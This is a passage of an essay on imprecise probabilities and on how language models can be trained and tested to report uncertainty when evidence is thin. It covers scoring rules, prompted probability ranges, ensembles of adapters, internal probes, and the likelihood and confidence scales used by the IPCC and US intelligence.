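| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on all three coins without showing how little evidence it has about the last two. More training on the same score does not help, because changing the model's probabilities would not improve its expected score.

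Training with a Brier reward teaches a model to reflect missing evidence in its stated confidence only so far as the missing evidence changes its average chance of being right. For example, removing a relevant paragraph from a HotpotQA question makes a correct answer less likely, so the model learns to state a lower confidence.

The derivation also assumes that there is an average, m, to report, but someone with an imprecise credence has none because she gives the possible chances no weights. Training avoids this problem by using frequencies. If 30% of the yes-or-no questions on which a model finds nothing useful turn out "yes", training pushes its report towards 30% on all of them, even though it has no specific evidence for 30% on any one. This gives a defender of sharp credences a way to arrive at a number for the jellyfish case, which Carr's believer lacked. But the number depends on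 which questions the developers chose, and it may be badly wrong for other kinds of questions. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error rose from 0.03 on questions like those used in training to 0.21 on the others.

### Training a model to report its own ignorance

Developers could instead ask the model for a distribution over chances, such as Beta(1, 1) for the untested coin and roughly Beta(5000, 5000) for the tested one. But a loss that rewards the right spread is hard to find.

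One popular loss averages the Brier loss over the reported distribution. If the distribution has mean m and variance v, and the outcome o is 1 or 0, the average is

(m − o)² + v

The variance only adds to the loss, so the model does best to put all its probability on a single value for the chance. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that this holds however few observations there are. For example, a model that has seen five heads in ten tosses minimises this loss by reporting that it is certain the coin is fair.

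The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, with a weight λ that the developers choose. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the distribution with the lowest total loss. They measured its spread on a scale from 0, for complete certainty about the coin's bias, to 9.97, for the uniform distribution.

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Spread after 10 tosses | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
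|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With a tiny weight, the model reports certainty after ten tosses. With a weight of 10, it reports as much ignorance after 100,000 tosses as it does after 1,000 tosses with a weight of 0.1. The spread shrinks as data come in, but its size also depends on the weight, which is unrelated to the coin.

A different loss formula would not solve the problem. Suppose two forecasters have different distributions over a coin's bias with the same average. By the same reasoning as before, any report has the same expected loss for both, so the same reports are best for both. No loss on single outcomes can therefore make each forecaster's own distribution her only best report. This result parallels the theorem on ranges, with distributions in place of sets, but its proof is much easier and does not assume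 continuity.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) makes the stronger claim that, under conditions it lists, such a loss cannot be proper, meaning that an honest report would sometimes do worse than another. One of the paper's two cases for yes-or-no questions seems too broad. A loss that applies the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution meets the conditions for that case, yet no report does better under it than an honest one. But this loss ignores the distribution's spread, so it doesn't help developers.

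They attribute the difficulty to the data, which contain only outcomes, while the model reports a distribution over chances. Grading that distribution directly would require a sample of different chances for the same coin, and the coin has only one. They conclude that learning to report such a distribution has to start from a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the model reports. Resilience likewise depended on the starting Beta distribution.

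### Several outcomes for the same question

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, like two tosses of the same coin. The model can use one answer when predicting the other, which they call cheating. Cheating doesn't help if the model's probabilities were already right, and it helps more the further off they were.

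Suppose developers toss each coin in a large collection twice. The coins' biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model can't tell the coins apart. The model learns that heads on one toss makes heads on the other more likely, so it gives two heads a probability of 1/3, rather than the 1/4 that is right for a fair coin. The difference, 1/12, equals the variance of the biases, which the table of coins lists as the epistemic part, 0.083.

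This is consistent with the result about single outcomes, because the loss is now computed on a pair of tosses. A pair has four possible results, and an ordinary strictly proper score rewards the model for getting all four probabilities right. The developers don't need to set λ or choose a prior. The spread that the model learns is how much the chances vary among coins in the collection that it treats alike.

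Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer before predicting the second. They prove that if the model uses the first answer whenever that improves its prediction, it is calibrated about the spread of true probabilities among questions it can't tell apart, as well as about the outcomes. In tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation with a limited view, their method estimated how much models did not know better than existing techniques did.

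*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number k of independent labels per input. Two labels reveal the average and variance of the chances, and additional labels reveal more of the distribution's shape. Anyone with k labels per input can also check whether a model is calibrated at that level, without knowing the true chances.

But most datasets have only one label per input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) finds that a model trained to predict pairs from such data can estimate its total uncertainty but cannot separate the two parts.

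For many forecasting questions, such as whether a government will fall before March, nobody could collect a second label. Two historians' records of the result would agree because they describe the same event. If developers treated those records as independent labels, the model would learn that the second always matches the first, and would treat all its uncertainty as ignorance. Some people would accept that conclusion about one-off events, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty would then be m(1 − m) for every question, which anyone could calculate from the reported probability m.

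Developers could treat similar cases, such as all minority governments in their third year, as repetitions of the same event. They would then have to decide which governments are similar enough, and when evidence is thin, they have little to base that decision on.

### Expert ranges at a children's hospital

The same loss of information occurred in an early medical expert system. In 1989 the statistician David Spiegelhalter worked with two doctors on a system to help Great Ormond Street Hospital in London diagnose heart disease in newborns over the telephone. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull describe the work in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, a 1989 paper that went online in 2013.

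Three heart specialists estimated how often babies with each of 27 diseases would show particular signs. The researchers asked them to avoid unjustified precision, so the specialists agreed on a range for each of nearly 1,000 probabilities. For instance, they thought 30% to 40% of babies with an underdeveloped left heart would be grunting.

The researchers checked the estimates against 200 new cases by replacing each range with its midpoint and calculating the Brier score. They acknowledged an "apparent loss of information" and justified it with the result derived above, that the mean is the best report under the Brier score. The experts did well on this test. Of the 297 findings whose range had a midpoint between 41% and 50%, 44% occurred. The experts did worse when they claimed certainty, since 74 of the 3,210 findings they had given a probability of zero occurred.

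The researchers used the widths of the ranges to decide how fast the system should learn. They treated the range of 30% to 40% as equivalent to having seen 91 babies with the disease, 32 of them grunting. One more grunting baby would raise the probability from 35% to only 36%. By the same formula, a range of 10% to 60% has the same midpoint but counts as fewer than four babies, so one more grunting baby would raise the probability to 49%.

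This method treats a range as a summary of a distribution. The researchers assumed odds of about 2 to 1 that the true frequency lay inside the range and called the choice somewhat arbitrary, so the method would not satisfy someone who regards the range as a credal set. But it shows that the width starts to matter with the second baby. Both ranges give 35% for the first baby and receive the same score, but they give different probabilities for the second, so one can score better than the other. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore thought the ranges should be scored by updating them after each case and grading every new prediction. A hospital can do this for a disease it sees repeatedly, but not for a question that arises only once.

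### Does a trained 50% misstate what the model knows?

Carr's answer to the charge that sharp credences claim too much knowledge also defends a model that reports 50% for the untested coin. A defender can treat the 50% as a betting rate, the price at which the model would take either side of a bet on heads. The report is then correct for both coins.

The Brier score gives a model no incentive to describe its evidence. A probability that leaves out the evidence isn't a lie if it is the best available guide to a bet, but it can mislead a reader who is deciding something other than whether to bet now. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance of heads for both a thoroughly tested coin and an untested one, and a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads costs 55p. Nobody should buy the ticket for either coin. But suppose the buyer can first watch a trial toss of the untested coin, and starts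 out treating every possible bias as equally likely. A head would raise the ticket's value to 67p, for an expected profit of 12p. She has a 50% chance of seeing one, so the trial toss is worth about 6p to her. A trial toss of the tested coin is worth nothing because it wouldn't raise the ticket's value above its price.

The strongest evidence for the betting-rate reading comes from forecasting tournaments, in which AI systems give sharp probabilities for events that happen only once. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), compared with a gap of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

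The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, also reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters, although its human results dated from 2024. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

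Systems that have to give a single number do about as well as the best people on one-off questions, such as whether a company will file to go public by March, even though the evidence rarely supports 37% over 38%. This success would be hard to explain if the numbers were arbitrary, so it counts against the view that a sharp probability is worthless unless the evidence determines it.

The tie in the Metaculus contest is weaker evidence against the view that thin evidence calls for more than a number. A good average score can come mostly from questions with plenty of evidence, and it doesn't show how a system did on the questions where it found almost none. Alexander thinks it is an open question how well AI forecasting will hold up on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such a forecast can't be scored if that election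 result never happens. The professionals in the contest also gave sharp forecasts, so the tie doesn't show whether a reader would have decided better with a range.

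## Getting ranges out of language models and testing them

Developers can get a range from a language model even though no ordinary scoring rule makes honest reporting of ranges the only best strategy. They can ask the model for a lower and an upper probability, take the smallest and largest of several models' sharp probabilities, or add a step to a trained predictor that turns each probability into a range. They then need tests to find out whether the range means anything.

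### Asking for two numbers

In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask the model directly for a probability range for each possible answer to a question. Their prompt defines the lower probability as "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct" and the upper as the largest the model considers "defensible".

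A program then checks that the lower probabilities add up to no more than 1, as they must if exactly one answer is correct. If a model gives four options lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1, the program prompts the model again. The upper probabilities must add up to at least 1, but the program doesn't check this because the researchers' measure of uncertainty over a whole set of answers uses only the lower ones. A model could therefore give each of four options a range of 0.1 to 0.2 and pass, even though probabilities in those ranges add up to 0.8 at most.

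To test the ranges, the researchers used a task that let them control how much the model knew. They asked GPT-5 mini to work out the rule of a letter puzzle from examples. The rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and then moves the letters round by one place. In the examples, each letter of the result also had some probability p of appearing in lower case. Marking ignored case, so several versions of an answer counted as correct. More examples help the model learn the rule, but which letters will be in lower case next time remains random.

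The researchers first kept the number of examples at 80 and raised p from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty implied by the model's plain confidence figure rose steadily, while the width of its ranges hardly changed. They then fixed p at 0.25 and increased the number of examples. The model's ranges narrowed as it made fewer mistakes, but its plain confidence figure still implied a lot of uncertainty. In this puzzle, the width of the ranges changed with the amount of evidence and hardly changed with the noise, as defenders of ranges would hope.

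### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Researchers don't control how much information a model has about real questions, so Yang and colleagues tested whether right answers tended to have narrower ranges. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence, or here a narrower range, than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

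The researchers drew 200 questions from each dataset and repeated the experiment five times. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions, and AmbigQA contains open-ended trivia questions. The table covers only the AmbigQA questions with a single right answer.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.859 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.669 |
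| Confidence in the best of four guesses | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.670 |
| Prompted range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Spread over five samples | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.598 |

Ranges clearly helped with Gemini. With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, the gain over plain confidence was 0.003, well within the variation between repeats. GPT-5's prompted range also did worse than a sharp method on each dataset, the best of four guesses on MMLU-Pro and plain confidence on AmbigQA.

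The best-of-four method asks the model for four answers with a sharp confidence in each and keeps only the top one. With Gemini on MMLU-Pro, it improved on plain confidence by 0.033, compared with 0.053 for the prompted range. Some of the benefit of asking for ranges may therefore come from making the model consider rival answers, which it can also do while giving a single number for each.

Yang and colleagues also tested which decision rule best matched the model's chosen answers on AmbigQA. Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If each answer is a bet that pays £1 when correct, that is the answer with the highest lower probability. This rule matched the model's choices better than picking the answer with the highest upper probability or the highest sharp probability. But a model that chose an answer first and then gave it the highest lower probability would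 produce the same match, so the fit doesn't show that the model follows the rule.

### Taking the spread over several models

If five models each put all their probability on a different one of five options, their average is 20% for every option. The average would be the same if all five models had given every option 20%. Keeping the smallest and largest probabilities distinguishes the two cases, because the range for each option is 0% to 100% in the first and a sharp 20% in the second.

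In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build such ranges from a single open model. They train five *adapters*, small sets of added weights that adjust a model while its own weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in their training settings and in the random resample of the training data used to train them.

The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. If Paris has a range of 0.6 to 0.9 and Lyon has a range of 0.05 to 0.3, it answers Paris. If Lyon's range reaches 0.65, it returns both. This rule, interval dominance, was too permissive for choosing the stallholder's stock, but it is a cautious test of when to answer.

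The researchers tried this with versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the systems gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. They gave single answers less often when the evidence was bad, as one would want from a range. When the researchers replaced a supporting fact with a wrong one, the share of single answers fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. On questions about a passage of text, the share fell from 31–48% to 4–8% when they replaced the passage.

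The ranges did less to improve the ranking of answers. On the four fifths of the passage questions where its ranges made it most confident, Gemma was right 85.0% of the time. Averaging the same five adapters gave 84.5%, and on another set of questions with passages, averaging did slightly better than the ranges, at 92.0% against 91.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the adapters' disagreement, and the ranges mainly add a way to decide when to answer without tuning a threshold.

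### Stretching a trained predictor

Training several versions of a large model takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from one trained classifier and shifts its probabilities until it fits the training data too badly. The method multiplies the odds of one label by the same factor for every input, and stops when the likelihood of the training data has fallen to a chosen fraction α of its original value. The highest and lowest probabilities the label reaches this way are its upper and lower probabilities.

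A model of a single coin shows the appeal, since the range narrows as tosses accumulate. With no tosses, every bias fits the data equally well, so the range is 0 to 1. With α set at 0.1, five heads in ten tosses give a range of 0.20 to 0.80, and 5,000 heads in ten thousand give 0.489 to 0.511. The choice of α matters when data are scarce. After the same ten tosses, an α of 0.5 would give a range of 0.32 to 0.68.

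The method loses this appeal when one classifier handles many different inputs. The factor is the same for every input, so the range for a label depends only on the probability the classifier already gave it. If the permitted factors run from 1/4 to 4, every 50% becomes 20% to 80%, whether the classifier has seen thousands of similar inputs or none. A classifier that gave heads 50% for both the tested and the untested coin would therefore give both the same range.

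Hofman and colleagues tested the ranges against labels from many people. If 70% of annotators call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, those shares serve as the true probabilities. The researchers measured how often the ranges contained these shares and how wide the ranges were, since a range from 0 to 1 always contains them. On pictures, their method matched or beat most rival methods. Ensembles were slightly better at spotting pictures unlike the training data but took far longer to train. The researchers also applied the method to models that handle tabular data and models that match images with text, but not to chat models.

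### Are the end points right?

A good AUROC doesn't show that the ranges are the right width, because it depends only on the order of the answers. Dividing every range's width by ten would leave it unchanged. A model could also get a good AUROC without conveying anything new, by always writing a range that runs from its plain confidence up to 1. Sorting answers by width would then be the same as sorting them by confidence.

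Two measures of a model's confidence can rank its answers about equally well but differ widely in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a forecasting model's stated confidence with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was right. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe, but the calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

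Yang and colleagues also compared the ranges with the distance between a model's answer probabilities and answer frequencies estimated from a large body of text. The ranges matched this distance better than the other measures did, but again only in rank order.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the ranges by sorting multiple-choice answers into 30 groups by confidence. The share of right answers fell inside the range in 24 of them. The failures were mostly among the most confident answers, where the ranges were too narrow. This is encouraging, but it concerns averages over many questions and can't show that the range for any one question was right.

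Comparing a model's spread with people's is harder when there is no right answer. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) used 500 story prompts, each with ten stories by different people. They had four models write 100,000 stories in total from these prompts, under five randomness settings. For each prompt, they measured how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and compared the region these measurements covered for people with the region for each model. The best match scored 0.434 out of 1, and a separate measure of overlap between the regions never exceeded 0.033.

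The study calls these regions credal sets, but each point in them measures variety, not the probability of a claim. The results are therefore little help in judging whether a model's range of 0.2 to 0.7 for rain is right. They do show that more spread isn't necessarily better. Models trained to follow instructions covered a region 1.7 times as large as people's, and models without that training covered about half of it, yet both matched people about equally badly.

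### When every model is ignorant

Disagreement between models indicates thin evidence only if models give different answers when they lack evidence. Five models asked about the untested coin will probably all answer 50%, so the range of their answers will have zero width, as narrow as the range for the coin with ten thousand tosses.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures two parts of a typical model's avoidable loss in predicting text. Pooling several models' predictions removes the first part, which equals the models' disagreement. The second part is the error that remains after pooling, and comparing the models can't reveal it.

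Models that share most of their training disagree much less than models trained separately. In experiments with small models, those that branched off from a shared run halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than independent models. Pairs of adapters added late in training disagreed a quarter to half as much as full models that branched off at the same point. Combined with the researchers' fitted formula for late branching, this suggests that the adapters disagreed roughly 8% to 15% as much as independent models.

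That is a serious worry for Manchingal and colleagues' ranges, which come from five adapters on one shared model. They acknowledge that errors in the shared model can remain even when all five adapters agree. Their test with harmful requests shows that agreement can mean little. The Gemma system gave a single answer to 97% of harmful requests but only 38% of harmless ones, because safety training had taught all five adapters to refuse in the same way. Adding adapters can only widen a range, so its end points also depend on how many the developers have the resources to use.

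The outlook for independently trained models is better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that as models grow, shared error shrinks faster than disagreement, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the models' total error. However, few developers will train a frontier model five times to measure this disagreement.

### Is a prompted range a report or an imitation?

A model may write "20% to 30%" only because people write such ranges in its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes this kind of imitation in a model trained on Classical Chinese texts. The model could distinguish real historical events from invented ones, in that it predicted text about the invented ones much less well. But it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions about things it had learned than on questions about things it hadn't, because these expressions were a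 stylistic convention in its training texts.

There is good evidence that models do more than imitate when they state a sharp confidence figure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model stores a confidence signal just after writing its answer and later retrieves it to produce the figure. This signal contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds an internal direction that controls stated confidence. Pushing a model's activations along this direction raises its stated confidence roughly in proportion to the push, and pushing them the opposite way lowers it.

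A model's stated confidence can still leave out much of the information in the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model's chain of reasoning rested on corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence only separated plausible-looking results from implausible ones.

Other probes come closer to the distinction between the two coins. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked at points in a text where a small model was unsure of the next token. If a much larger model was sure, they treated the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge; if not, they treated it roughly as chance. Probes on the small model's activations separated the two with an AUROC above 0.9, and still above 0.8 when the researchers trained them on Wikipedia and tested them on code. But the method counts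 anything neither model knows as chance, so it is least reliable where evidence is thin for everyone.

*U-Space* (2026) used pairs of prompts to find internal directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence. The similarity between these directions was 0.51 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Models thus seem to represent these kinds of uncertainty differently, whereas a single probability of 50% doesn't show whether evidence is scarce or conflicting.

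None of these probes reads a lower and an upper probability from a model. They make it plausible that a model contains more information than one number can convey, but they don't show that a prompted range reflects that information. The letter puzzle doesn't settle this either, because the examples are in the prompt, and a model that had merely learned that people give wide ranges after seeing little evidence would have behaved the same way. This hardly matters to a reader if the widths are right. It matters more for questions that a model answers from memory, where it has no examples to count.

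### What would count as validation

The easiest problems to start with are those where arithmetic fixes both ends of the correct range. In Lyon's urn of black, red and blue balls, for example, the known number of black balls fixes the range for blue at 0 to 0.7. Researchers could generate thousands of such problems with new numbers and unfamiliar wording. If a model gets them wrong, people have no reason to trust its ranges for wars or elections.

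A harder test would change the amount of evidence while keeping the best single estimate fixed. The range should be narrower after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses than after 5 in 10, and it should stay the same if only the wording of the question changes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* points out that most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt, so they can't show whether the wording matters. Researchers could also add new evidence, as Li and colleagues did with coin tosses, and check whether the model's probability moves most on the questions where its range was widest.

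For forecasts of real events, a test should compare the model's ranges with ranges of one fixed width around its sharp forecasts. Even if the model's ranges contain the observed frequency in nine out of ten groups of similar questions, the fixed-width ranges might do just as well. The model's widths are informative only if its ranges are narrower on average for the same coverage, or have better coverage at the same average width.

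Evidence from inside the model would help to rule out imitation. Researchers could train a probe to predict the width of the model's range on coin and urn problems, then test whether the probe also works on questions the model answers from memory. They could then strengthen the signal the probe detects. If the model's ranges report a real internal state, the model should give wider ranges and become more likely to look for more information before acting.

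A model could pass all of these tests and still give an arbitrary range for the stranger's bag. We can't calculate the chance of toothpaste after a jellyfish, and there is no large set of similar bags to check the range against.

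## What an honest report should contain when evidence is thin

A visitor asks an AI system whether the ferry to a small island will be running again by 1 June. The system finds one local news article, a month old, which says the ferry has broken down and the shipyard is waiting for a part. From records of similar repairs, the system estimates that the ferry has a 60% chance of running by 1 June if the part has arrived and a 10% chance if it hasn't. It has found nothing about whether the part has arrived. If it must guess, it gives a 40% probability that the part has arrived, so its probability that the ferry will be running by 1 June is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%.

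### Five answers to one question

The system could answer the visitor in at least five ways:

| Report | What it commits the system to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "30%." | A betting rate | Over many such reports, the events happen much more or less than 30% of the time |
| "Between 10% and 60%." | The evidence doesn't settle on any one number in the range | Over many such reports, the frequency falls outside the range |
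| "30%, but I expect that to move by about 25 points once somebody asks the shipyard about the part." | A betting rate and a forecast of its own revision | Its numbers regularly move much more or much less than it predicts |
| "The ferry will be running by the end of the year." | A weaker claim, of which it is fairly sure | The ferry isn't running by then |
| "I don't know." | It has nothing useful to add | When pressed for numbers on such questions, it does better than someone who knows nothing |

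Only the fourth report could be proved false by what happens to this one ferry, but it doesn't help a visitor who has to book for June. The bare number is the easiest to score, but she can't tell from it that one phone call could double the estimate. From the range, she can guess that something important is missing, but not what it is. If the system says "I don't know", she never learns that the outcome depends on the part, which she could ask the shipyard about herself.

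### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often have to report on thin evidence, and both use one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted its current version in 2010. In the US, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for analysts. The two bodies define similar words quite differently:

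| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks climate scientists to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as a probability. Scientists should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say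 so. They should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Under these rules, a report would call heads "about as likely as not" for the tested coin and give no likelihood for the untested one.

US intelligence analysts may give a likelihood even when the evidence is poor. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tells them to explain how confident they are in the basis for the judgment, but never to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write that the ferry is unlikely to be running by 1 June, then add in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one old article.

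Both systems have had problems. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. In a 2019 critique that ODNI later released (NIU, 2024), the US National Intelligence University found that agencies define confidence differently, that senior readers have found it confusing, and that most analyses seem to default to "moderate". The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a cleaner system in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped it.

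In practice, people also tend to confuse likelihood with confidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which printed a likelihood scale but used none of its terms in the key judgments. Readers learned that the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and that the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". They would naturally have thought the agencies differed on how likely this was.

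NIU gives an example of why the likelihood and confidence scales are hard to separate. You can plausibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that you have moderate confidence in this, but it makes no sense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that you have low confidence. A confidence level also isn't a prediction, so nobody can show that "low confidence" was wrong.

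### Forecasting one's own revision

A forecaster who is unsure of her 30% can keep it and give a number for how far she expects it to move, rather than replacing it with "fairly unlikely". She has to name the new information she has in mind, such as a call to the shipyard or another hour of reading, because one might change her probability much more than the other. She could also estimate how far her number is from the one a panel of skilled forecasters would give.

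Suppose her probability is p now and will be q after the call. If she is coherent and will condition on what she learns, the average of the possible values of q is p. It follows that

expected (q − p)² = expected q² − p²

Now consider p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. It is also the Brier penalty that a forecaster expects when she reports p honestly. Its expected fall after the call is

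p(1 − p) − expected q(1 − q) = (p − p²) − (p − expected q²) = expected q² − p²

The right-hand sides are the same, so the expected squared movement of her probability equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). For the ferry:

| What the shipyard says | Probability | New probability q | Squared movement | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part has arrived | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| The part has not arrived | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
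| Average | | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Before the call, p(1 − p) is 0.21. The call lowers it by 0.06 on average, and she expects her Brier score to improve by the same amount. The "about 25 points" in the third report comes from the square root of 0.06, which is about 0.245.

The equation also explains the Sylvania example. Because q(1 − q) is never negative, the expected squared movement can't be more than p(1 − p). The root-mean-square movement is therefore at most 50 points for a probability of 50%, about 22 for 95% and about 10 for 99%, so someone who says "almost certainly" has little room to claim low confidence as well.

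A report can also distinguish the two coins by stating how far one toss would move the probability of heads. Someone who considers every possible bias of the untested coin equally likely starts at 50% and expects one toss to move that by 17 points, whereas one toss of the tested coin would hardly move her 50% at all.

People can observe how a probability moves, unlike the right width for a range. The theorem that no single score can reward an honest range assumes that the score depends only on the report and the outcome. Here the score can also use q, just as a second toss of the same coin let us score opinions about its bias.

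If we grade p with the Brier score and the predicted squared movement by its squared distance from the actual squared movement, the forecaster could gain a little by shifting her reported probability from 30% towards 35%. This is because the movement depends on p as well as q. From 35%, the two possible results are equally far away, so she can predict the squared movement exactly.

The developers can use the equation to avoid this. They can ask her for the expected value of q(1 − q), which doesn't depend on p, and grade her answer by its squared distance from the actual value of q(1 − q). Her best report is then 0.15, for the same reason that her best report under the Brier score is her actual probability. Anyone can subtract 0.15 from 0.21 to get the expected squared movement of 0.06.

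Another problem is that the system produces q itself. It could predict that it won't move and then ignore the phone call. To prevent this, the developers could get q from a fresh copy of the system that hasn't seen the prediction and is judged only by its Brier score.

Once enough questions have resolved, the outcomes also provide a check on a model's revisions. If the revisions are sound, the average squared movement in its probabilities should match the average improvement in its Brier score. Suppose a model's probability jumps by 25 points whenever somebody rewords the question. Its average squared movement is 0.0625, but its Brier score doesn't improve, so the jumps are noise.

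A probability can be expected to move little even when there is little evidence behind it. If a fire destroyed every record of whether a medieval town had a hospital, a historian's estimate of 50% may never move. She could say how far it would move if the records turned up, but nobody could check her answer.

Someone who holds a credal set has a different difficulty, because she may only be able to give a range for how far she expects her credence to move. Suppose she has no idea whether the part has arrived, so her credence that it has ranges from 0% to 100%. Her credence that the ferry will be running therefore ranges from 10% to 60%. The expected squared movement in that credence when she learns about the part also varies across her set. It is 0 for the probability functions that are certain about the part, and 0.0625 for one that gives a 50% chance that it has arrived.

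But every member agrees that the probability will be 60% if the part has arrived and 10% if it hasn't. She can report those two numbers, and anyone who finds out whether the part arrived can grade the one that applies with an ordinary Brier score. This is a better answer for the visitor than any of the original five, and it doesn't require a guess about the part. It works because the ignorance is about one question that somebody can answer. With the stranger's bag, a question whose answer would make the committee agree on a probability for toothpaste is hard to find.

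### Does a precise number carry information?

A system could instead avoid false precision by rounding. Friedman and colleagues tested rounding on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. They used seven bands for the US likelihood terms, three for confidence levels, and two for phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not.

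| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Loss with seven US bands | Loss with three bands | Loss with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' huge losses come partly from questions on which their penalties were close to zero, so that a small increase was a large percentage. Their median losses were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%. But rounding to three levels made even the untrained forecasters less accurate, so their numbers contained information that "low", "moderate" and "high" would have lost. Rounding to seven bands made most people only slightly less accurate.

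These results support giving a number, but they are less informative about cases where evidence is thin. The researchers did not sort the questions by how much evidence people had, and the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed. Rounding forecasts to the middle of seven equal bands made the whole group's forecasts near 50% only 1.3% less accurate, and many forecasts with little evidence presumably fall in that range. Rounding also differs from reporting a range, because a range can accompany the number instead of replacing it.

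### How readers take ranges and hedges

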